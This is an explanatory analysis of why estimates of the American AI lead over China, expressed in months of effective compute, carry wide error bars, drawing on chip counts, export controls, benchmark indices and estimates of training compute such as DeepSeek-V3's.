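# Why estimates of an AI lead in effective compute carry wide error bars

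## What "months ahead" means when it is computed from effective compute

People usually express a country's or company's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) in months. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told a Harvard audience that the American lead over China was "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang gave six to nine months in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also said six to nine, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In 2025 he had said three to six, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

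People who estimate the lead in months rarely explain what they measured, though most mention computing power. Sullivan credited the lead largely to chips. He said that China makes about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, and that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. If that 40 percent is a fraction of Nvidia's output, the American advantage is only 2.5 to 1. Wang put American computing capacity at roughly 7 times China's, and 80,000 Hours put it at roughly 16 times. These ratios accompany similar leads in months, which is odd if the months are calculated from computing power. The mismatch arises partly because the ratios describe different things, and partly because some of the leads were estimated from test scores rather than chips.

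Analysts who want to convert an advantage in chips into a lead in months use effective compute, which is the amount of computation that goes into training a model multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it.

### From arithmetic to effective compute

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023.

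In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to continue text from large collections drawn mostly from the internet. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Analysts could once nearly ignore post-training. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 percent to 7 percent. For these two companies, a figure that covers only pre-training now leaves out most of their training compute.

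Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, relative to a reference year or method. OpenAI measured it on image recognition. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days of training (one teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations per second for a day). In 2019, EfficientNet reached the same accuracy with 0.069 teraflop/s-days, or 44 times less. OpenAI compares the effect to inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012, and anyone comparing the two years has to adjust for that, as with dollars.

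Effective compute adjusts the amount of compute used for improvements in training methods. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of its last one, using new methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. With the old methods, the developer would have needed 10 × 3 = 30 times the last run's compute to do as well, so its effective compute has risen thirtyfold.

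### Turning a ratio into months

A ratio of effective compute is not yet a length of time. To make it one, the analyst has to assume a yearly growth factor. If the leader's effective compute multiplies by *g* every year, then *m* months ago it was smaller than today by a factor of *g* raised to the power *m*/12. The leader stood where the follower stands now when that factor equalled today's ratio between them, *R*. Solving for *m* gives the compute-implied lead:

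lead in months = 12 × ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a ratio of 16 and a growth factor of 15, which could come from a fivefold yearly rise in training compute and a threefold rise in efficiency. The logarithms are 2.77 and 2.71, so the lead is about 12 months.

The sixteenfold ratio is an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that compares the computing power of the top American labs with that of the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the Institute turns it into a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. Chinese models trail by only about seven months on average, and the Institute estimates that distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) narrows the gap by about six and a half months. Putting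 16 straight into the formula also assumes that both sides' algorithms are equally efficient and that both sides turn their stock of chips into training runs in the same proportion.

Because of the logarithm, multiplying the ratio by a given factor adds a fixed number of months to the lead. At fifteenfold yearly growth, each doubling of the ratio adds about three months. Going from 16 to 160 would add about ten months to the twelve, and doubling the lead would require squaring the ratio, to 256. A chip count that is wrong by a factor of two therefore changes the estimate by only about three months, but that is half of the lead that Sullivan described.

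The growth factor is in the denominator, so faster progress makes the same ratio worth fewer months. Squaring the growth factor halves the lead. A general speed-up in AI research would therefore shorten the American lead in months even if China gained no chips, though each remaining month would represent more progress. Nobody knows the growth factor well. An essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× per year for the algorithmic part alone, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×.

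### Behind by how much, and who is behind whom

The derivation above finds how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The same formula gives both gaps, but with different growth factors. The backward-looking gap depends on the leader's past growth, which is at least in principle a matter of record. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's future growth, and so on chips not yet bought and methods not yet found. The two gaps are equal only if both sides grow at the same steady rate. A follower that is about to lose access to rented chips could be six months behind by the backward-looking measure and a year or more behind by the forward-looking one.

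scaling01 worked out both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Its estimated score matched what the American frontier had reached four to five months earlier. Looking ahead, the trend lines of two Chinese labs reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, after roughly seven to twelve months. Those months count from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April, though. The central projections both fall in late December 2026, which is between five and six months after Kimi K3's own release. Anyone who took the published range as the wait still to come in July would have been off by more than three months, through nothing worse than a different starting date.

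The estimate also depends on whether the comparison is between countries or labs. Sullivan compared countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, which gives the sevenfold ratio that Wang used. The sixteenfold ratio compares leading labs. The difference matters because individual projects, not countries, train models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the compute concentrated in a single project is what counts, and that both countries spread their chips over many companies and non-AI uses. If one country split its chips equally among seven developers, a rival with a seventh as many chips could match any one of them by pooling its own.

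For the same reason, "the American lead" is the leading American company's lead over the leading Chinese company. Other American companies may have no lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, a weighted score over many tests, scaling01 found Google already behind the Chinese models in July 2026.

### Reading months off the Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders seldom know a model's effective compute, so many published estimates of a lead start from test results. But any one test, or benchmark, is useful for comparing models only for a short while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 percent.

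The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the method with data on about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They borrowed the idea from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Every model gets a single number for its capability, *C*. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then sets

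expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

so that a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope governs how sharply scores rise around that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent; on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes a 90 percent interval with each score. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and the record in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2, was 174.

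A gap in points can be converted into months because the best score has risen at a fairly steady rate. The lag in months is the gap divided by the points gained per year, times 12. In Epoch AI's data for December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a gap of 7.4 points. At 14.3 points a year, the pace scaling01 later fitted to OpenAI's models, the lag is about six months. At the 25 points a year fitted to Anthropic's models, it is less than four months. Excluding Mythos Preview from the Anthropic series lowers the pace to 18.1 points a year and raises the lag to about five months. The scores are also uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.2 ran from 148.8 to 157.2, which is wider than the gap between the two models.

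Dividing a gap in ECI points by a yearly rate is equivalent to using the formula for effective compute if ECI points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as analysts commonly assume. The index itself does not depend on that assumption, because Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark scores alone, without data on compute or release dates. The ECI is therefore a useful check on estimates of leads that start from chips. However, Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, that scores shift when new data come in, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

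### Where the unit breaks down

Effective compute resembles a price index in that the result depends on what is compared. The multiplier for algorithmic efficiency varies with the task and the older method used as the baseline, so the same design can have several correct multipliers. In OpenAI's figures for English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less training compute than a 2014 system to reach that system's quality. A larger Transformer needed 9 times less than a better 2016 system, at a higher level of quality.

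The definition also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. In experiments described in Epoch AI's essay, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, rose from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two Transformer runs of those sizes differ by a factor of 30 in training compute, but by a factor of about 124 if each is converted into LSTM terms with its own multiplier.

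Measuring effective compute in LSTM terms makes the ratio between two developers larger, but it need not change the lead in months. The yearly growth factor is larger too, and the two changes cancel in the formula as long as capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute for both LSTMs and the original reference design. The lead can be wrong when an analyst takes the ratio in one unit and the growth factor in another. This is easy to do, because the ratio usually comes from counting chips and the growth factor from benchmark studies, each with its own reference models.

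The definition also works poorly for distilled models. A model that learns from a larger model's outputs can reach a given score with a small fraction of the usual compute, which makes its developer look extremely efficient. But according to the same essay, distillation does not get a developer past the level that larger models have already reached. Effective compute estimated from a follower's scores may therefore overstate what the follower could do on its own.

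A new paradigm would make the estimate even less reliable than these problems do. With a new method, each doubling of compute might raise ability as much as a thousandfold increase did before. Two runs that differ by a factor of two in the new unit would then differ by a factor of a thousand in the old one, and a growth factor from before the change would not describe progress in either unit. There may also be abilities that the old methods could not have produced with any amount of compute, in which case the ratio is infinite and the formula has no answer. OpenAI acknowledged a milder version of this problem in its own figures, since the 44-fold gain starts from AlexNet and leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. If a leader has such a method and the follower does not, the lead lasts until the follower discovers or obtains it, and that time cannot be calculated from a count of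 chips.

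## From chip counts to the compute one developer can use

Analysts who estimate a lead from hardware start with chips because they can trace them through company accounts, customs figures and satellite images of data centers. But the formula requires the computing power that a single developer uses for training. To estimate this, analysts convert the chips sold into a common unit, then multiply by the fraction in working data centers, the fraction of those that run AI, the fraction of those under one developer's control, and the fraction of those used for training. The public data are fairly good for sales but get sparser with every later step.

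### Chips made and sold

Few chipmakers publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts from the revenue in their earnings reports and divides it among their products. It also draws on company statements, analysts and the press. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which it can check against shipments that Nvidia has disclosed, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's large data centers provide a minimum for the Trainium count, but the central estimate rests on indirect evidence.

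Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarises Epoch AI's data, that total grows 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. At that pace, chips less than a year old provide about 70 percent of the total (63 to 76 percent across the interval). An estimated ratio between two countries' computing power can therefore go out of date within a year.

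China makes few of these chips. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.5 percent of Nvidia's 2.96 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, even on assumptions it calls very aggressive. Sullivan's 4 percent appears to be the same kind of figure.

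Domestic production is a poor guide to how much compute China can use, because China also buys and rents chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, Epoch AI, 2025) reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million processors to China. China also gets smuggled chips, which nobody can count well because the trade is hidden.

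A change in American export policy can shift the ratio of US to Chinese computing power more than any error in counting chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no chips there and nobody smuggled any. If it approved sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chips, the advantage would fall below 4 times. If other American chipmakers sold comparable products too, China could come out slightly ahead. In January 2026 the US government allowed sales of the older H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that up to a million could go to China under the rule. That is about twice what Huawei would make in a year at its late 2025 rate. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, according to 80,000 Hours, so estimates of permitted exports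 are no more reliable than estimates of smuggled ones.

### What one chip is worth

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Peak speed is how fast the chip could calculate if data always arrived on time, and 8-bit means each number takes up eight binary digits. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. In another estimate for 2026, again without exports or smuggling, IFP puts the American advantage at 21 times if Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit speed and 49 times at their 4-bit speed. For an estimate of training compute, the right figure depends on how much of the training developers can do in 4 bits.

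Huawei's Ascend 910C is harder still to convert. Its rated speed is 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second against the H100's 989 trillion, which makes it worth 0.76 of an H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested it and found about 60 percent of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman read this as 60 percent of the H100's rated speed, or 593 trillion operations. But the H100 also falls short of its rated speed, and SemiAnalysis measured it at 700 to 750 trillion. If both chips are compared at these lower speeds, the Ascend is worth about 0.8 of an H100, slightly more than the 0.76 based on rated speeds. If DeepSeek was already comparing two measured speeds, the Ascend is worth about 0.6.

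A chip also has to fetch numbers from its memory, and when it runs a finished model on long texts, fetching speed can matter more than calculating speed. The 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second and the H100 3.3, so the two are nearly equal for that job, and the 910C has more memory. Training a large model is different because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. Huawei's own network for connecting chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

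Software widens the gap in training. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, came out twelve years before Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as poorly documented and prone to crashes. ByteDance and Tencent said they would use Huawei chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. All of Huawei's own disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips. These observations date from mid-2025, and the situation may be improving. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek was moving its software from CUDA to CANN. Still, an analyst who counts every Ascend chip as 0.76 probably overstates how much training China can do and understates how many users it can serve.

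### From chips sold to chips at work

A chip contributes nothing until someone installs it and supplies it with power. Satellite images show construction progress on a large data center's buildings and cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside. The delay between sale and operation matters because the stock of chips grows so fast. If every chip took six months to start running, only about 55 percent of the computing power sold so far would be in operation. An equal delay in both countries cancels out of the ratio of their computing power, but a six-month delay in one country alone would shift it by a factor of 1.8.

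Chip counts can overstate a company's AI compute because some chips do other work. The AI Futures Project points out that Google, for example, does not use its whole stock for AI. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI, though such cards are normally sold for gaming and design. A count of flagship AI chips leaves those cards out and so understates China's AI compute.

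Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips partly from Nvidia's regulatory filings, which break down revenue by customer without naming them. Some of those customers may be resellers, so Epoch AI compares the filings with what large technology companies spent on Nvidia products. For Google, it also uses reports on the company's own chips. Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to tell who uses it, because developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of the compute that leading developers use, whoever owns it.

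A developer also doesn't use all of its compute to train models for release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024. The rest had to cover both training its public models and running them for users. SemiAnalysis's much higher figure for pre-training early that year is consistent with this only if it includes experimental runs. Differences in how developers divide their compute can offset a large difference in chips. A developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power can match the rival's training compute if it uses 40 percent for training and the rival uses 10 percent.

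### Renting abroad

For several years Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not buy. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of such chips, and that data centers there supplied computing power to China. 80,000 Hours calls renting the largest channel through which China gets American computing power. Its examples include a cluster that ByteDance runs in Norway and Tencent's rentals from the American company Oracle. Customs figures place these chips in Malaysia or Norway, so China's total includes them only if an analyst counts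 by user rather than by location.

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license to supply a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or certain other countries remote access to computing power above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of a modern training cluster. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The requirement also applies when a provider trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

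It is uncertain how much compute this will remove. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had pushed for a law to give it the authority. BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Anyone challenging the rule could cite its earlier position. Still, there are early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases for lack of chips, and a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centers.

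### One stock of chips, many ratios

The size of the US lead over China in compute depends on whether one compares countries or individual companies. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of about 5. It also estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. The ratio is about 15 between Google and DeepSeek, and 5 to 10 between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

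The Project then assumed that from 2026 China would pool two-thirds of its 15 percent share of the world's compute in a single national effort, giving that effort 10 percent. It expected the leading American project to have 15 to 20 percent, as American companies also concentrated their chips somewhat. The ratio between the two projects falls to between 1.5 and 2, although the countries' relative shares of chips have not changed. The Project considered this a conservative case, with nearly complete pooling in China, hardly any in the United States, and continued weak enforcement of export controls.

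These shares and the scenario are now dated. In late 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI were still developing separate models. The Project also expected China's share to stay near 15 percent through 2027, but Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China. Two-thirds of 10 percent is 6.7 percent, so an American leader with 15 to 20 percent would have 2.2 to 3 times as much. If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips, it could still reduce the American advantage considerably, and analysts can't predict that decision from chip counts.

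IFP's ratio of 16 between the leading American and Chinese labs measures the compute they can use today, since, according to ChinaTalk, it includes what Chinese labs rent abroad. It therefore doesn't have to be derived from national totals. If this ratio and the sevenfold ratio between the countries are both accurate, the top American labs hold a share of their country's compute at least twice as large as the top Chinese labs' share of China's.

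The ratio of 16 includes rented chips, so the new American rule could quickly make it outdated. If the Chinese labs rented half of their compute and lost access to that half, the ratio would double to 32 even if the American labs installed no new chips.

Other comparisons between labs are consistent with 16 but don't confirm it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have ten to a hundred times the compute of Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

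| American advantage | What the ratio compares | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2 | Leading project in each country, if China pools its chips (AI Futures Project) | 2025, for 2026–27 |
| 5 | All advanced AI chips in each country (AI Futures Project) | 2025, for 2024 |
| about 7 | Computing power that has gone to each country since 2022 (Bogaart and colleagues) | 2026 |
| about 16 | Compute available to the top labs, including rented chips (IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk) | 2026 |
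| 21–49 | New computing power in 2026, without exports to China or smuggling (IFP) | for 2026 |

### Total compute and the single model

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country's total compute matters more for deploying AI than for matching any one model. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can therefore still assign enough of them to one important project. Its smaller total limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many approaches they can try and how many people can use the results. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. With roughly ten times China's compute, he writes, the United States could employ proportionally more of them.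 (The shares in his own chart, 77 and 12 percent, give a ratio closer to six.)

If Heim is right, the ratio of national totals is the wrong input for estimating a lead in months, because that lead is between the best model on each side. But he also expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, and the best Chinese model still trailed on the ECI that December. The compute used for research may explain part of the difference. A follower that already knows which methods work can skip many of the failed experiments and needs little more than the compute for the final run. A developer without that knowledge has to run the experiments too, and OpenAI used more compute for research in 2024 than for everything else combined.

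Heim expected export controls to matter more as training runs grew. He estimated that replacing a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might require 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Blablová and Rahman note that Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 chips of all types in 2025. Replacing one such cluster would therefore have taken three-quarters of the year's planned output.

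## How large the training runs are

The chips a developer controls limit how large a model it can train, but the formula for the lead uses the compute that went into the training run itself. Analysts estimate this either by counting the operations the model's design requires or by calculating how much the chips could have done in the time they ran. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, explains that the institute prefers to count operations when the developer has published enough details. The chip-based method usually requires guessing how busy the chips were.

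### Two ways to count, tried on DeepSeek-V3

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

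A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those a token passes through. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an estimate 18 times as large.

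The formula gives a slight underestimate because it omits part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. That part is left out because it grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), gives about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Some developers also count comparisons between a token and the ones after it, which the model doesn't need, and their method gives a total of about 4.1 × 10²⁴.

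The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That is 2,048 chips for about 54 days. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilization for large runs, so the estimate is 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. All three operation counts fall within that range.

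The two methods are less independent than they look. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip ran at 385 trillion operations per second, 39 percent of its peak. That speed is the operation count divided by the time the chips took, so multiplying it by the chip-hours necessarily gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ again. The chip-hours do show that the run needed only a normal level of utilization.

Utilization also depends on which peak speed the analyst chooses. For the same run, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives only 23 percent. It assumes a different version of the H800 and uses that version's peak for 8-bit arithmetic, since DeepSeek did much of the training in 8 bits. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization of this peak would have estimated 4.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, up to twice the engineers' count.

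DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can check its parameter count. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in the model's configuration file and got 653 billion parameters for the experts that tokens choose among, which fits the stated total. Outsiders can't check the number of training tokens or chip-hours this way. But to hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would have had to understate both in similar proportion, and Epoch AI found no evidence that it did.

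### Estimates without disclosure

Most leading American developers don't publish their models' parameter counts or the number of training tokens, so estimates of training compute sometimes rely on leaks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at typical utilization the run would have used roughly 2 to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

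Without a leak, analysts estimate a model's size from its speed and price. Smaller models run faster, so speed hints at the number of active parameters. Epoch AI used it to guess that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the originals. But speed doesn't indicate the number of training tokens, which is also part of the formula. Price is a worse guide because it includes the developer's margin. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, a similar model built on V3. Epoch AI thought most of the 27-fold difference was probably OpenAI's markup.

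A company's data centers set an upper limit on the size of its training runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If all of them had been H100s and had trained one model for three months at 40 percent utilization, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which came out that August, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 23 times fewer.

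Benchmark scores are the remaining evidence. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed, and combines the results with anything known about the developer's chips. This assumes that the model is about as efficient as those used to fit the curve, which can be badly wrong. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 138.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while DeepSeek's R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ and scored 139.3. Even if the Grok 3 estimate is ten times too high, Grok 3 used almost nine times R1's compute for about the same score.

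A developer with unusually good algorithms gets high benchmark scores, so inferring the size of its training run from those scores gives too high a figure. An analyst who then multiplies that figure by algorithmic efficiency to estimate a lead in effective compute counts the same advantage twice. Epoch AI itself advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

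Epoch AI labels its estimates by how large their error could be, and each label stands for a 90 percent interval. The table also shows how much an error of that size would change a lead implied by compute, assuming the fifteenfold yearly growth used earlier.

| Label | Error factor, up or down | Shift in the lead | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 5 months | DeepSeek-R1 (4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
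| Likely | 10 | 10 months | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10²⁴) |
| Speculative | 31 | 15 months | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵), Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶) |
| Unknown | no estimate | – | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |

The labels are rough. Each describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and tokens, so the compute may be better known than the label suggests. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but its dataset lists GPT-4 as Likely.

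The uncertainty is mostly in the American estimates, because Chinese developers have published many of their best models and the leading American developers have not. GPT-5's estimated compute is 16 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. If GPT-5's figure is off by its full error factor, the ratio could be anything from 0.5 to about 490. Under the formula, the American model could then be anywhere from three months behind to 27 months ahead. OpenAI's much larger budget makes the low end hard to believe, but that judgement relies on evidence other than the compute estimates.

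### Misreadings of DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek-V3's training run is the best documented in the comparison and the one people have misread most. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours, including some work after pre-training, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Commentators nevertheless compared DeepSeek's training costs with its rivals' total spending. The headline of ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*, for instance, compared R1's cost with big technology companies' "massive AI spending".

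The $5.6 million figure is plausible for what it covers, but renting the 2,048 chips for a whole year at the same rate would cost $36 million. Estimates of DeepSeek's total hardware spending don't refute the figure, because they cover chips that a company uses for years and for many runs. It would be fair to compare the figure with the cost of another developer's final run.

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by adding reinforcement learning, and it disclosed less about this stage. Epoch AI reconstructed the main part from about 8,000 training steps. Taking the numbers of questions and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work, it assumed that in each step the model tried 1,024 questions 64 times each, with answers averaging 4,000 tokens. That comes to about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. Half as many questions would halve the estimate, and a second round of reinforcement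 learning may have used as much compute as the first. These uncertain amounts are small compared with V3's pre-training compute, so Epoch rates its estimate of R1's total, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as "Confident".

In the popular comparison of DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, the compute estimate for o1 is far weaker than the one for R1. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure of 4 × 10²⁵ speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o with relatively little post-training. Set against Epoch AI's figure for R1, it suggests that DeepSeek matched OpenAI with a tenth of the compute. But if the error factor of 31 applies, o1 could have used anywhere from less compute than R1 to 300 times as much. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, implies about 1.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4o alone, more than four times Epoch AI's figure for all of o1.

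Even a true tenfold difference would not prove that DeepSeek had better algorithms than OpenAI, because R1 came out later, when more was known about how to train such models. Despite the small size of DeepSeek's run, Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that the company was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

### Why one run no longer captures the input

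Even an exact count of the compute in the final run would leave out most of the compute used to develop the model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that three companies put into training runs for the models they released. The share was 9.6 percent of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent of $141 million for MiniMax, and 12.3 percent of $216 million for Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). MiniMax and Zhipu had disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

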